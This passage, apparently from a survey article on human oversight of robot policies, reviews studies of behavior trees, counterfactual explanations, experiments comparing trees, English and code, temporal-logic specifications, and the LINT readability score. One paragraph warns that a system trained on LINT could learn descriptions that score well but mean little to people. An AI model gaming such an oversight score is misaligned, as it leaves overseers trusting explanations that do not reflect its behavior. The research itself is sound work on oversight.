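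Participants watched a video of more than eight minutes about how this worked, then had half an hour to teach the robot three areas of an apartment. Afterward they answered questions with three options each. Those who had no further help averaged 39%, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. Some participants had first set up the robot's behaviors themselves in a visual editor. Those who had only this extra help scored 70% on questions about behaviors, compared with 35% for those with no extra help, but they were no better at teaching the robot. A live display of the robot's conditions and choices didn't measurably improve scores.

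Participants who succeeded in teaching the robot knew more about how it worked. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that this knowledge improved the interaction, but they tested it afterward, so participants may equally have gained it by succeeding. Either way, the low scores are a reason not to assume that a care worker will understand a behavior tree because roboticists find it clear.

### Asking why

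People who can't read a tree may still be able to get answers from it, because software can work out what the tree would have done in other circumstances. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, use this to answer questions of the form "Why A and not B?" Their method has four steps:

1. While the robot runs, the software records what each node returns and every change in the robot's variables, such as the measured fill level of a cup.
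2. A program converts the tree into a causal model. For each node, the model represents whether it received a tick and what it returned, and links these values by the rules for Sequences and Fallbacks. The designer adds which variables each node reads or changes, and how the variables affect one another.
3. The program restores the recorded situation, changes one value at a time, and recalculates everything that depends on it.
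4. Any change that would have led to B instead of A becomes an explanation. If no single change does, the program tries changing two values together, then three, up to a set limit.

Suppose the robot finds a half-full cup, announces that it is full and leaves it on the counter. The overseer asks why it didn't pick up the cup. Applied to the first tree above, the method would test changes such as these:

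| Change | What the tree would have done | Explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill level is 0.1 instead of 0.5 | "Cup is full" fails, so the Fallback moves on to "pick up cup" | Yes |
| "Detect cup" returns Failure | The top Sequence stops before it reaches the Fallback | No |
| "Say" returns Failure | Its Sequence fails, so the Fallback moves on to "pick up cup" | Yes |

The answer in the first row is sensible. The robot left the cup because the fill level was 0.5, and would have picked it up at 0.1. The answer in the last row, that the robot left the cup because the announcement worked, is strange, and it shows the loudspeaker fault described earlier. An overseer who would never have found the fault in the tree might well notice it in that answer.

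The overseer would have to pick it out from other answers, though. Love and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that runs memory exercises and is controlled by a behavior tree of 33 nodes. The method produced about ten explanations per question on average, and sometimes as many as 37.

To test whether the explanations were correct, Love and colleagues changed one trait of the simulated user, such as frustration, found the first point at which the robot behaved differently, and asked why. The explanations included the changed trait in all 196 cases and took half a second on average. Given the same information, two small language models identified the trait in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Those models are well behind current ones, and the researchers acknowledge that a better-designed system of language models might do better.

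The perfect score depends on conditions that a real kitchen won't meet. The program had an accurate model of the simulated user, and it assumes that a node always gives the same result for the same input, which isn't true of a gripper that sometimes slips. The program also explains the robot's decision using the robot's measurements. If a dark glaze looks like coffee to the camera, the program will still say the fill level was 0.5, which accurately explains the decision even though the cup's fill level is wrong. Love and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people understand the explanations.

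### Scripts in which order doesn't matter

Some robot behavior, such as greeting visitors, has no end point. Berenz and colleagues had a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 write such behavior in PLAYFUL, a language whose scripts become behavior trees when they run. These scripts are declarative, meaning they specify what should happen under which conditions instead of listing steps. They are also reactive, because the software evaluates every line continuously.

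One of their examples is a robot that searches for a ball, looks at it once it sees it, and grasps it when it is close. In simplified notation, with invented priority numbers, the script looks like this:

```
detect_ball
head_search                  priority 1
targeting ball: look_at      while seen, priority 2
targeting ball: grasp        while close
```

Ordinary Python for much the same behavior could be:

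```
while True:
    ball = detect_ball()
    if ball is None:
        head_search()
    else:
        look_at(ball)
        if close(ball):
            grasp(ball)
```

In the Python version, the `else` shows that the robot stops searching once it has found the ball. In the script, the reader has to know that `head_search` and `look_at` both move the head, and that the one with higher priority controls it. The script handles change better. If `grasp` takes three seconds, the Python loop waits, and the robot won't notice that the ball has rolled away. The script stops the grasp as soon as the ball is no longer close. The script is also easier to extend, since a new line can go anywhere, but that line may override an existing line's control of the head or the arm.

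Berenz and colleagues tested the approach on Pepper, a humanoid robot, with one behavior for greeting visitors and another for keeping people away from a location. The agent wrote working programs from only the language's documentation, a tutorial and a description of the robot's functions, but it put much of the logic in the Python modules that the scripts call. Only 40 of the 81 conditions, priorities and similar elements were in the scripts. An expert then wrote guidelines requiring the script to describe the behavior completely, so that nobody would need to read the Python, and to show safety limits. With these guidelines, 76 of 95 elements were in the scripts.

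This is a large improvement for an overseer who reads only the script, though 11 conditions that affect the robot's behavior were still in the Python code. The scripts may also have been hard to read, because 56 of their 76 elements were priority assignments, and a reader can interpret a priority only by comparing it with the others. Berenz and colleagues call the scripts easy to understand but leave user studies to future work.

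## Experiments that compare formats with human readers

Researchers can test whether one format is easier to understand than another by writing a policy in several formats, showing each to different people, and asking them what the robot will do. Few researchers have done this. In the most direct comparison, from 2022, people predicted a car's actions better from a diagram than from English. In a 2023 experiment on a harder task, people were bad at judging robot specifications in every format.

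### One driving policy in four formats

In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) tested 231 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The participants watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), the journal report of the same experiment, describes the car's policy as a complete decision tree of depth three. The tree has seven yes-or-no questions and eight actions, and reaching any action takes three questions. It came from a collection of 200 policies that people had designed.

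Each participant received the policy as a tree diagram, a paragraph of English, a simplified English version with indentation, or a program made of if-else statements. A smaller, invented policy shows how these differ. Here is the program:

```
if car_ahead_is_close:
    if left_lane_is_free:
        move_left()
    else:
        slow_down()
else:
    speed_up()
```

The paragraph could be:

> If the car ahead is close, move left if the left lane is free and otherwise slow down. If the car ahead is not close, speed up.

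And this is the tree:

```
         Is the car ahead close?
          yes /           \ no
 Is the left lane free?    Speed up
     yes /      \ no
  Move left    Slow down
```

The experiment began with a one-minute video of the car, which ended in a crash for some participants and at a finish line for others. Participants then watched four eight-second clips. After each, they chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up, and rated their confidence. They then repeated the tasks with the policy to help them. Finally, they filled in a survey about how useful, easy to use and trustworthy they found the explanation.

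Tambwekar and colleagues combined the predictions and confidence ratings into a score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

The subscripts $b$ and $a$ stand for before and after the explanation. For each question $i$, $\delta$ is $+1$ if the prediction was right and $-1$ if it was wrong. The confidence $c$ runs from 0.2 for "not confident at all" to 1 for "extremely confident".

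Suppose someone first gets two questions right and two wrong, all at confidence 0.6. The second sum is then $0.6 + 0.6 - 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. With the explanation, the same person gets three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, so the first sum is $3 \times 0.8 - 0.4 = 2.0$. The score is $2.0 - 0 = 2.0$.

The score can also rise without any better predictions. A person who gets three right and one wrong both times gains 0.8 points just by raising their confidence from 0.6 to 1. Tambwekar and colleagues therefore also counted right answers. These were the main results:

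| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right answers with the explanation | Tree better than both English versions |
| Score | Tree and program better than simplified English |
| Rated usefulness | Simplified English better than tree and program |
| Rated ease of use | Tree and both English versions better than program |
| Rated trust | No significant difference between formats |

Readers gave an estimated 1.26 more correct answers with the tree than with simplified English, and 1.14 more than with the paragraph. These are large differences for a test of four questions. The program's advantage is less certain because it appeared in the score but not in the number of correct answers.

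Participants predicted better with the tree but rated simplified English as more useful. The figures also don't suggest that simplifying the English helped them predict. A developer who asks users which format they like best could therefore choose one that leaves them worse at predicting.

Participants' comments suggest why the program was unpopular. One wrote that it made them doubt their first choice, and another called it "functionally useless". A participant who had the tree wrote that it drew their attention to the other car that mattered most to the decision. Seeing the car crash in the first video worsened participants' attitude toward it but didn't measurably change their scores.

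### Readers with little computing experience

Tambwekar and colleagues report that participants with little computing experience had better prediction scores with simplified English than with the tree (by 2.16 points) or the program (by 1.44). The care worker may therefore do worse with the format that performs best overall.

But these figures are inconsistent if they are plain averages. Tambwekar and Gombolay report that only 46 of the 231 participants had any computing experience. If the other 185 did 2.16 points better with simplified English, those 46 would have had to do about 21 points better with the tree to give it an overall advantage of 2.52. The largest possible difference is 16, because the score runs from −8 to 8.

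More likely, 2.52 is the tree's advantage for experienced participants, and inexperience reduces it by 2.16. Among inexperienced participants, the tree would then be about 0.4 points ahead, and the program would be even with simplified English. The counts of correct answers follow the same pattern, with the tree's advantage of 1.26 shrinking by 1.01. The journal version's reference to improved "relative prediction scores" also fits this reading.

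If this is correct, inexperienced readers did about equally well with the tree and with simplified English, and the tree's large advantage depends on roughly a dozen experienced people per format. In that case, the experiment is fairly good evidence that experience changes which format works, but weak evidence that everyone should get trees. Participants also rated their own experience, on a four-point scale.

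### Judging everything a specification allows

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 participants to judge whether a specification guaranteed that a robot would win a game, a harder task than predicting the next move. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and the team also invited experts in formal methods, the field that studies such specifications.

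The game was a version of capture the flag on a grid. A blue robot had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never moved. A specification in signal temporal logic restricted the blue robot's route without fixing it. Participants had three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every route that meets it wins.
- It is invalid, because no route can meet it.
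- It is invalid, because at least one route that meets it loses.

Each participant judged 30 of the 60 cases. They saw some specifications as formulas, some as English with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. They practiced with each format beforehand and earned 67 cents for each right answer.

Participants got 45% right on average. Guessing among three answers would give 33%, so they understood something. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

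Participants leaned toward accepting specifications. They were usually right about valid ones, but when a specification allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. For an overseer, accepting a bad specification is a worse error than rejecting a valid one, because it lets dangerous behavior through.

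The format did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants preferred English. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect on accuracy either, but all the specifications were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

Participants' confidence gave almost no indication of whether they were right. They were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident either way. People more familiar with formal methods tended to be more accurate, but scores varied a lot even among these 13.

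These results contradict the common claim that formal specifications are interpretable. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe temporal logic as interpretable or explainable, and found 25 that made such a claim about formal specifications. Of these, 22 cited no social-science research to support their way of making specifications readable. The other three cited some but didn't use it in their methods. None of the 25 tested whether anyone besides the authors could interpret the specifications.

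### Making readers work through examples

Careless reading could explain some of the errors, so Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, made people work through examples before they answered. Their 55 participants played a similar game, in which the robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without getting too close to its opponents. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give an average score of 50%.

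One group judged whether a specification was valid without having to draw routes. The other participants had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won before calling it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before calling it invalid. Some of them also got automatic feedback on whether their routes obeyed the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
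| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy did not differ significantly, so people took almost twice as long for little or no benefit. These figures exclude eight participants who had evidently given up. About a third of the routes people drew without feedback broke the specification, which means many people had misread it.

Some people misjudged a specification even though they understood it well enough to find winning routes. When a specification was invalid, the people who wrongly accepted it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They seem to have taken these routes as proof that it was valid, but three winning routes don't show that every route wins. One participant used a better method, which was to imagine a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. If the specification prevented that, the only remaining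 danger was that the robot might not reach the goal in time.

### Why format mattered for the car but not for the game

An invented specification for capture the flag shows why translation into English helps so little:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}\,\text{at flag} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\,\text{at home}$$

In English, this reads "At some point in the first 20 steps, the robot is at the flag, and at some point in the first 30 steps, the robot is at home." Most people would probably take this to mean that the robot fetches the flag and returns. But if the robot starts at home, it meets the second condition at step 0. It can then walk to the flag and stay there.

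The English sentence contains the same flaw as the formula, and a decision tree that asks about the two conditions would contain it too. A correct version puts one condition inside the other:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}\big(\text{at flag} \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\text{at home}\big)$$

Now the robot must be at home within 10 steps of being at the flag. To notice the difference, a reader must think of the route that breaks the first version, and none of the formats highlights that route.

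Unfamiliar symbols are only part of the difficulty. Siu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students learning Z, another formal language, interpreted the symbols correctly 89% of the time but incomplete operations 63% of the time.

The driving task is much narrower. The clip shows the situation, and the reader answers three questions to find the one action the tree gives for it, perhaps repeating this if the car makes several moves. A diagram probably helps because the path is easy to follow, whereas in a paragraph the reader has to work out which "otherwise" belongs to which "if".

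In the game, the reader has to consider every route the specification allows. If a robot can stay put or move in four directions, the number of possible routes over 30 steps is

$$5^{30} \approx 9 \times 10^{20}$$

A good argument can cover every route, so readers don't have to check them one by one. But finding that argument, or a route that disproves it, is the hard part, and changing the layout helps little with that.

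So a good format may help an overseer predict the robot's next action, but there is no evidence yet that any of these formats lets people judge all possible behavior reliably. This explanation was made after the fact, and the experiments also differed in their participants, notation and payment, which could also explain the results. Accuracy in the game was so low that a moderate effect of format might not have shown up. A better test would show people the same policy in the same formats and ask them both to predict the next action and to judge all possible behavior. A tree may also help with the second task if it is small enough for people to check every path.

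Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked students and researchers whether one particular run satisfied a temporal-logic formula. Those participants did better than the ones in the game, as this explanation would predict, but they also had some training in the logic and only two answers to choose from. Like the participants in the game, they made more mistakes when the run didn't satisfy the formula.

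### Small policies and accurate explanations

All of these policies and specifications are far smaller than real robot software. The highway tree, with seven questions, is small even compared with the 59-line lunar-lander policy. A diagram may lose its advantage when it is so large that the reader has to scroll. The highway experiment also used only one policy, so some of its results may depend on that tree.

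The program in that experiment was also simpler than most code policies, and participants didn't have to account for primitives that fail. Neither experiment included a behavior tree or a state machine. We can infer little about behavior trees from the results for decision trees, which run differently.

No language model wrote any of the explanations. In the highway experiment, the English paragraph came from a set of human-written descriptions according to the 2022 report, but from a template according to the 2024 report. Either way, it matched the policy. A VLA's text trace may not match what the robot does, so these experiments probably overestimate how well people would predict a robot's behavior from such a trace.

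Participants also had little time with each format. The highway survey took 18 minutes on average, and Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest repeating the experiment over several days. An overseer who regularly reads the same kind of program might find it easy with practice.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

English explanations did better than decision trees in another driving experiment. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025), 30 people guided a simulated car through a city laid out as a seven-by-seven grid. At each intersection, a digital assistant suggested a direction and explained it with a sentence, a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted, or a camera image with the important regions colored in. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

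Participants preferred the sentences and made fewer mistakes with them than with the other formats. In earlier work by two members of the team, Tambwekar and Gombolay, participants had predicted better with trees.

The tasks explain much of the difference. Silva and colleagues planted a clue in every wrong suggestion, such as a mention of the weather, and participants had learned these clues beforehand. A suspicious word is easier to spot in a single sentence than in a tree full of colored boxes. Participants also assessed one suggestion at a time and didn't need to understand a whole policy. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how people would do with text from a model.

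A second experiment tested whether the assistant should choose the format for each person. Participants made fewer mistakes when it used both their preferences and their performance to choose than when it followed their preferences alone or chose at random. This approach is sensible because the format people like isn't always the one they use well, but it requires a way to measure their mistakes. The assistant in the simulated city had the shortest route for comparison, whereas a household robot will often have no way to check whether its overseer was right to approve a plan.

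Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, used code that a language model wrote to analyze sales data, not to control robots. Their participants worked in marketing or sales and had no professional programming experience. The model also explained the code in English, and the researchers corrected the explanations to match the code. Participants saw only the explanation and had to list its flaws. They knew that the AI often made mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus.

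In one task, the model had to estimate how much sales could rise if the price were set between \$800 and \$1,200, but it tested only \$1,000. Five of ten people noticed this when the explanation was in paragraphs, and eight of nine did when it was in separate steps. When each step also listed two alternative methods, only four of nine noticed.

This was the only flaw that the separate steps made much easier to find. On four of the eight tasks, people found the most flaws when they saw alternatives, although these flaws were unrelated to the alternatives. The groups were small, so such differences may be partly chance. But the results suggest caution in showing overseers the options a model rejected, since extra information can distract them from a simple mistake.

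Participants were worst at noticing what was missing. None of the ten people in the first survey named useful variables that the model should have added to its analysis. A care worker could similarly miss that a plan to put the cup in the sink includes no check for whether the cup is full.

Ratings of model-written explanations can also mislead researchers. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compared Python's standard error messages with versions rewritten by a language model. Programmers rated the rewritten messages as more readable and less demanding, but these ratings did not match the objective results. Together with the highway experiment, this is a good reason not to treat users' satisfaction as evidence that they understand a robot.

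Other recent studies are useful but don't compare formats. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people worked out which action a decision tree would choose in situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust. To keep the task simple, they used only the tree, so the results don't show whether a program or a paragraph would have worked better. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) found that 60 participants programmed robots better when they had several kinds of AI assistance, but all of them worked with behavior trees.

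The wording of the question also affects what a study measures. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people read text explanations of simulated rescue agents and, as one of their tasks, stated the agent's next move according to the explanation. This tests whether the text is clear. To test whether people can predict the agent, researchers must also compare the answers with what the agent does, because a clear explanation can lead everyone to the same wrong prediction.

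If people judge single runs better than whole specifications, overseers may not need to read specifications. They could label example runs as acceptable or not, and software could infer the rule. *CEDAR* (2026) does something similar for an agent in Minecraft. It needed eight corrections from a person to learn a rule about sleeping at night and five to learn one about mining only at night.

That person was one of the researchers, so the experiment doesn't show how well other people would do. A wrong correction can also teach the software the wrong rule. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a similar method for temporal logic, in which a teacher labels runs and answers questions in ordinary language. It leaves a study with human users, who sometimes give wrong labels, to future work.

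## Scoring readability without human readers

The highway experiment took 231 people to compare four versions of one small policy, so researchers can't test every program this way when a search produces hundreds. Researchers who publish code policies often skip human testing, and *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) calls interpretability "inherently guaranteed" when a policy is a program.

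Studies with human readers are costly, and suitable readers can be hard to find. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) discuss the second problem in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*. People who evaluate explanations of an ordinary classifier only need to know its subject, but readers of a code policy must also be able to program. Bashir and colleagues therefore used language models in place of human readers, while Kohler and colleagues measured run time and program size.

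### Putting a program into words and back

The LINT score (for "LLM-based interpretability") rests on the assumption that a program is readable if someone could rebuild it from a plain description of what it does. The method has four steps:

1. A language model, the explainer, receives the program and a guide to its programming language, and describes the program's behavior in English. The prompt forbids jargon and line-by-line instructions.
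2. Another model checks the description against these rules. If it breaks them, the explainer writes a new one.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, writes a program from the description without seeing the original.
4. Software compares the behavior of the two programs.

For a program $\pi$, the score is

$$\text{LINT}(\pi) = B\big(\pi,\; R(E(\pi))\big)$$

where $E$ is the explainer, $R$ is the reconstructor and $B$ measures how similar the two programs' behavior is, from 0 to 1. A common choice for $B$ is the share of situations in which both programs choose the same action. The rules in the first step are essential. Without them, the explainer could dictate the code, or even all the weights of a neural network, and the reconstructor could copy them down.

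One of the test programs steers Karel, the simulated grid robot from the LEAPS experiments, through a maze to a marker:

```
while noMarkersPresent:
    if rightIsClear:
        turnRight
    else:
        while not frontIsClear:
            turnLeft
    move
```

OpenAI's GPT-4 described a robot that turns right whenever it can, otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear, then moves forward, and stops at a marker. From this description, GPT-4 wrote:

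```
while not markersPresent:
    if rightIsClear:
        turnRight
        move
    else:
        if frontIsClear:
            move
        else:
            turnLeft
```

The new program checks the robot's right side again after every left turn. That side then faces the wall that was just in front of the robot, so the two programs behave identically and this attempt scores 1.

Other attempts at the same program went wrong, and the program's average score was 0.63. Because results vary this much, Bashir and colleagues make five attempts per program. In 2023 they used the best of the five scores, but in a later paper they used the average, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

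### Programs made hard to read on purpose

Bashir and colleagues tested LINT without human readers by scoring ten plain C programs for tasks such as computing factorials, and ten winning entries from a contest for obscure C code. All the plain programs scored 1 and all the obscure ones scored 0.

This test was easy because the contest rewards code that is as unreadable as possible, and because the reconstructor can write the program from memory once a description mentions factorials. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a similar shortcut. A model asked to predict the output of a Java program recognized the function name `binomialCoefficient` and used a memorized formula instead of following the code.

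A harder test used MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players collect resources, train units and fight. Bashir and colleagues took 20 programs that play it and padded them with code that has no effect. Without padding, the rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals in 94.5% of situations. This fell to 86.6% with some padding and 73.2% with more.

By this measure, a program rebuilt from a heavily padded one was no closer to the original than another of the 20 programs was. Two different programs from that set agree in 73.3% of situations, probably because so many actions in this game consist of workers collecting resources. A LINT score of 0.73 can therefore mean that the description conveyed nothing distinctive about the program.

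It's also uncertain how well such tricks approximate what people find difficult. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 50 computer science students to predict the output of short functions. The students got 40.5% right with the original code, 38.7% when the variables had meaningless names, 34.2% when the order of execution was disguised, and 31.1% with both changes. In Python, some renamed versions were no harder than the originals. The study didn't test padding, the method Bashir and colleagues used for the game.

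### A comparison with 93 readers

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, compared LINT with human readers recruited through two computing departments. Thirty-three people read five Karel programs, and 60 read four MicroRTS programs, two of which were padded versions of the other two. They rated how interpretable each program was from 1 to 5, then chose which of several videos showed its behavior. These are the Karel results:

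| Program | LINT | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 0.93 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze | 0.63 | 4.03 | 69% |
| FourCorners | 0.01 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Seeder | 0.02 | 2.53 | 66% |
| TopOff | 0.05 | 3.09 | 31% |

LINT's correlation with the ratings was 0.447 for Karel and 0.278 for MicroRTS, but its correlation with choosing the right video was only 0.204 and 0.126. The video question matters more to an overseer because it tests whether people understood the program. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026), which compares models with 63 people who read Java code, likewise sets aside readers' own statements that they understood. The video question is still an imperfect test, because some participants said they could easily rule out wrong videos for Seeder.

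The low correlations with the video answers make LINT look worse than it is. Bashir and colleagues correlated the score with each person's answer, and people often gave different answers about the same program. The averages in the table imply that the highest correlation any score with one value per program could have reached was about 0.31 for Karel and about 0.15 for MicroRTS.

The small number of programs is a more serious problem. For Karel, LINT mainly separated two easy programs from three hard ones, so a score that gave StairClimber and Maze a 1 and the others a 0 would have matched the video answers just as well. In MicroRTS, padding lowered the average ratings from 3.90 to 3.40 for one program and to 3.19 for the other, but it didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers.

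Still, putting the program into words and back does seem to add something over asking for a rating directly. When Bashir and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the same programs from 0 to 1, its ratings had a correlation with people's of 0.02 for Karel and −0.16 for MicroRTS.

### Timing and measuring a policy

Kohler and colleagues estimate simulatability without a language model. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the work of choosing it by hand, and the size of the program as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

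For a fair comparison, they first train decision trees, linear rules and much smaller networks to imitate the same neural network. They then rewrite each of these policies as plain Python that performs one operation at a time. This matters because software libraries can do all the multiplications in a network at once, which would make a network seem almost as simple as a tree, even though a person working by hand has to do them one by one.

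Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With letters in place of the fitted numbers, it works like this:

```
y0 = a0*position + b0*velocity + c0
y1 = a1*position + b1*velocity + c1
y2 = a2*position + b2*velocity + c2
action, best = 0, y0
if y1 > best: action, best = 1, y1
if y2 > best: action = 2
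```

The three scores are for pushing left, not pushing and pushing right, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Each score requires two multiplications and two additions, so all three require 12 operations. Finding the highest takes two comparisons, so choosing an action takes 14 operations in total.

A three-level decision tree would need three comparisons. A network with two hidden layers of four units each would need 82 operations: 36 multiplications, 36 additions, eight comparisons inside the network and two at the end. For this task, a rule that pushes the car in whichever direction it is already moving needs only one comparison.

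Kohler and colleagues evaluated roughly 40,000 policies in this way. Their measurements broadly agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to interpret than linear rules and networks. Simpler policies didn't always perform worse. But no kind of policy offered the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task, so a developer can't assume a tree will always be the best choice.

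Computer time is only a rough guide to human effort, even for these small policies. A processor multiplies two numbers about as easily as it compares them, whereas most people can compare 0.31 with 0.28 at a glance but need paper to multiply them. Timing therefore probably understates the advantage of trees. The operation count also stays at 14 whatever the nine fitted numbers are, although a reader would find the policy much easier to follow if most of those numbers were zero.

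### What a good score can hide

When programmers are free to compress their code, a smaller program can be harder to read. For three of the C tasks, Bashir and colleagues list plain programs of 18, 11 and 16 lines and obscure versions of 9, 6 and 4 lines, respectively. Kohler and colleagues avoid this problem by writing every policy in the same plain style, but a language model that writes robot code has no such restriction.

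Robot code also calls primitives, whose readability these scores don't measure. The cup program would score very well on size because it has six lines, even though `detect` may be a neural network with millions of weights. Timing the program would include the time that network takes, but wouldn't show whether a slow function is readable or opaque. LINT has the same limitation because its reconstructor gets a list of the available functions, so it can put `is_full` back in the right place without information about how it works or how often it is wrong.

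None of these scores measures whether a reader would notice a fault. One of the behavior trees makes the robot pick up a full cup if the loudspeaker is broken. If the explainer misses this fault and describes the intended behavior, the reconstructor will probably write a tree without the fault. The two trees differ only when the loudspeaker fails, so LINT will be 1 unless the test includes a broken loudspeaker. If the explainer notices the fault and describes it, the rebuilt tree will contain it too, and LINT will again be 1. In the cup program, changing the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 would change which cups the robot leaves behind, but it would not affect the program's size and would barely affect its speed.

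The choice of test situations makes this worse. Bashir and colleagues compare actions in situations the original program encounters when it runs. This is reasonable for measuring typical behavior, but an overseer who has to judge everything a robot could do worries mostly about rare situations.

They also warn against using LINT as a training target. A system rewarded for a high score could learn to write descriptions that help the reconstructor but mean little to people. Using LINT to choose among a few finished programs is safer, because none of them was optimized for a high score.

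### LINT with better models

Both LINT papers used GPT-4, and models have since become much better at reading code. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, with analysis tools, solved 8 of 20 test programs compiled into machine code. It solved four of the six with a single layer of disguise, but none of the most heavily disguised ones. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to rebuild what disguised code does, which is the skill LINT rewards, instead of restoring its original text.

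A current model would probably identify the padding in the MicroRTS programs as useless and leave it out of its description. The padded and original versions would then score about the same, although people would still find the padded ones just as tedious. With a strong enough model, almost every program could score close to 1, and LINT would no longer distinguish between them. This is a prediction, since nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with human readers using a 2026 model.

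A LINT score depends on the model as well as the program. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) uses a similar round trip to grade models, checking whether they can encode something and then recover it exactly. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) has models turn programs into descriptions and back. Errors along the way produce slightly different programs, which are useful for checking whether software tests catch mistakes. A readable program can likewise get a low LINT score if the model describes it poorly. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model with the same prompts.

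A more capable model isn't necessarily a better substitute for a person. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave seven small open models the same tasks as the 50 students. The best model got 64% right on the original code, compared with the students' 40%. Across tasks, the four reasoning models' accuracy correlated with the students' at between 0.30 and 0.47, while the correlations for the other three were close to zero. Phi-4-mini had the highest correlation, but it answered at most 6% correctly at any level of disguise. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the figures may not carry over.

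If a strong model rebuilds every program, the amount of reasoning it needs might still show which ones people find hard, but this measure would need checking against human readers first. In the same study, the models' reasoning generally grew longer as the programs were disguised more heavily. The students took about a minute longer once the names became meaningless, but heavier disguise did not slow them further.

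Another option is to measure how unlikely a language model rates each part of the code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, compared this measure with recordings of programmers' brain activity. It peaked where the programmers showed signs of confusion, and larger peaks went with stronger signs. A typical example is `int R = 3 + V1++;`, which uses and changes a variable in the same expression. Splitting it into two statements makes it clearer.

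This could help developers find lines to rewrite before an overseer reads them. It is less likely to reveal faults in how ordinary lines work together. For example, the two lines that could make a robot drop the pasta box contain nothing unusual, and a programmer could read both without confusion and still miss the danger.

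## Checking policies with simulators, provers and other tools

A readable program can still make a robot drop a pasta box, and a readability score won't reveal that fault. Other software looks for such faults by comparing a policy, or the motion it produces, with a written requirement. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 of these checkers. Each takes a context, such as the goal and the sensor readings, and a candidate, which can be anything from one short movement to a whole policy. It returns a score, which may be just pass or fail.

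An overseer can use a checker's score without understanding the policy, but still has to judge whether the checker tested the right thing. How the overseer judges this depends on whether the checker examines the plan, the program or the motion.

| Level | What the checker takes in | What it returns | What a person still has to judge | Which policies it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The task and a list of steps | Missing, misplaced or repeated steps, or a list of broken rules | Whether the steps achieve what the person wanted | Structured plans directly, free text after a translation |
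| Program | Code, a requirement and assumptions about the inputs | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | Whether the requirement and the assumptions are right | Code policies, especially in a small language |
| Motion | A record of positions, speeds and forces during a run | Warnings, or the distance from each limit | Whether the limits are sensible and the runs cover enough situations | Any policy, including a VLA |

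### Reviewing a plan before the robot starts

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, review household plans that another system has written. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model translates the task into a temporal-logic formula, and a conventional program checks the formula's syntax.
2. A language model goes through the plan one action at a time, looking at the neighboring actions and the terms in the formula. It keeps, moves or deletes the action, or adds a missing one.
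3. The review repeats until the plan stops changing.

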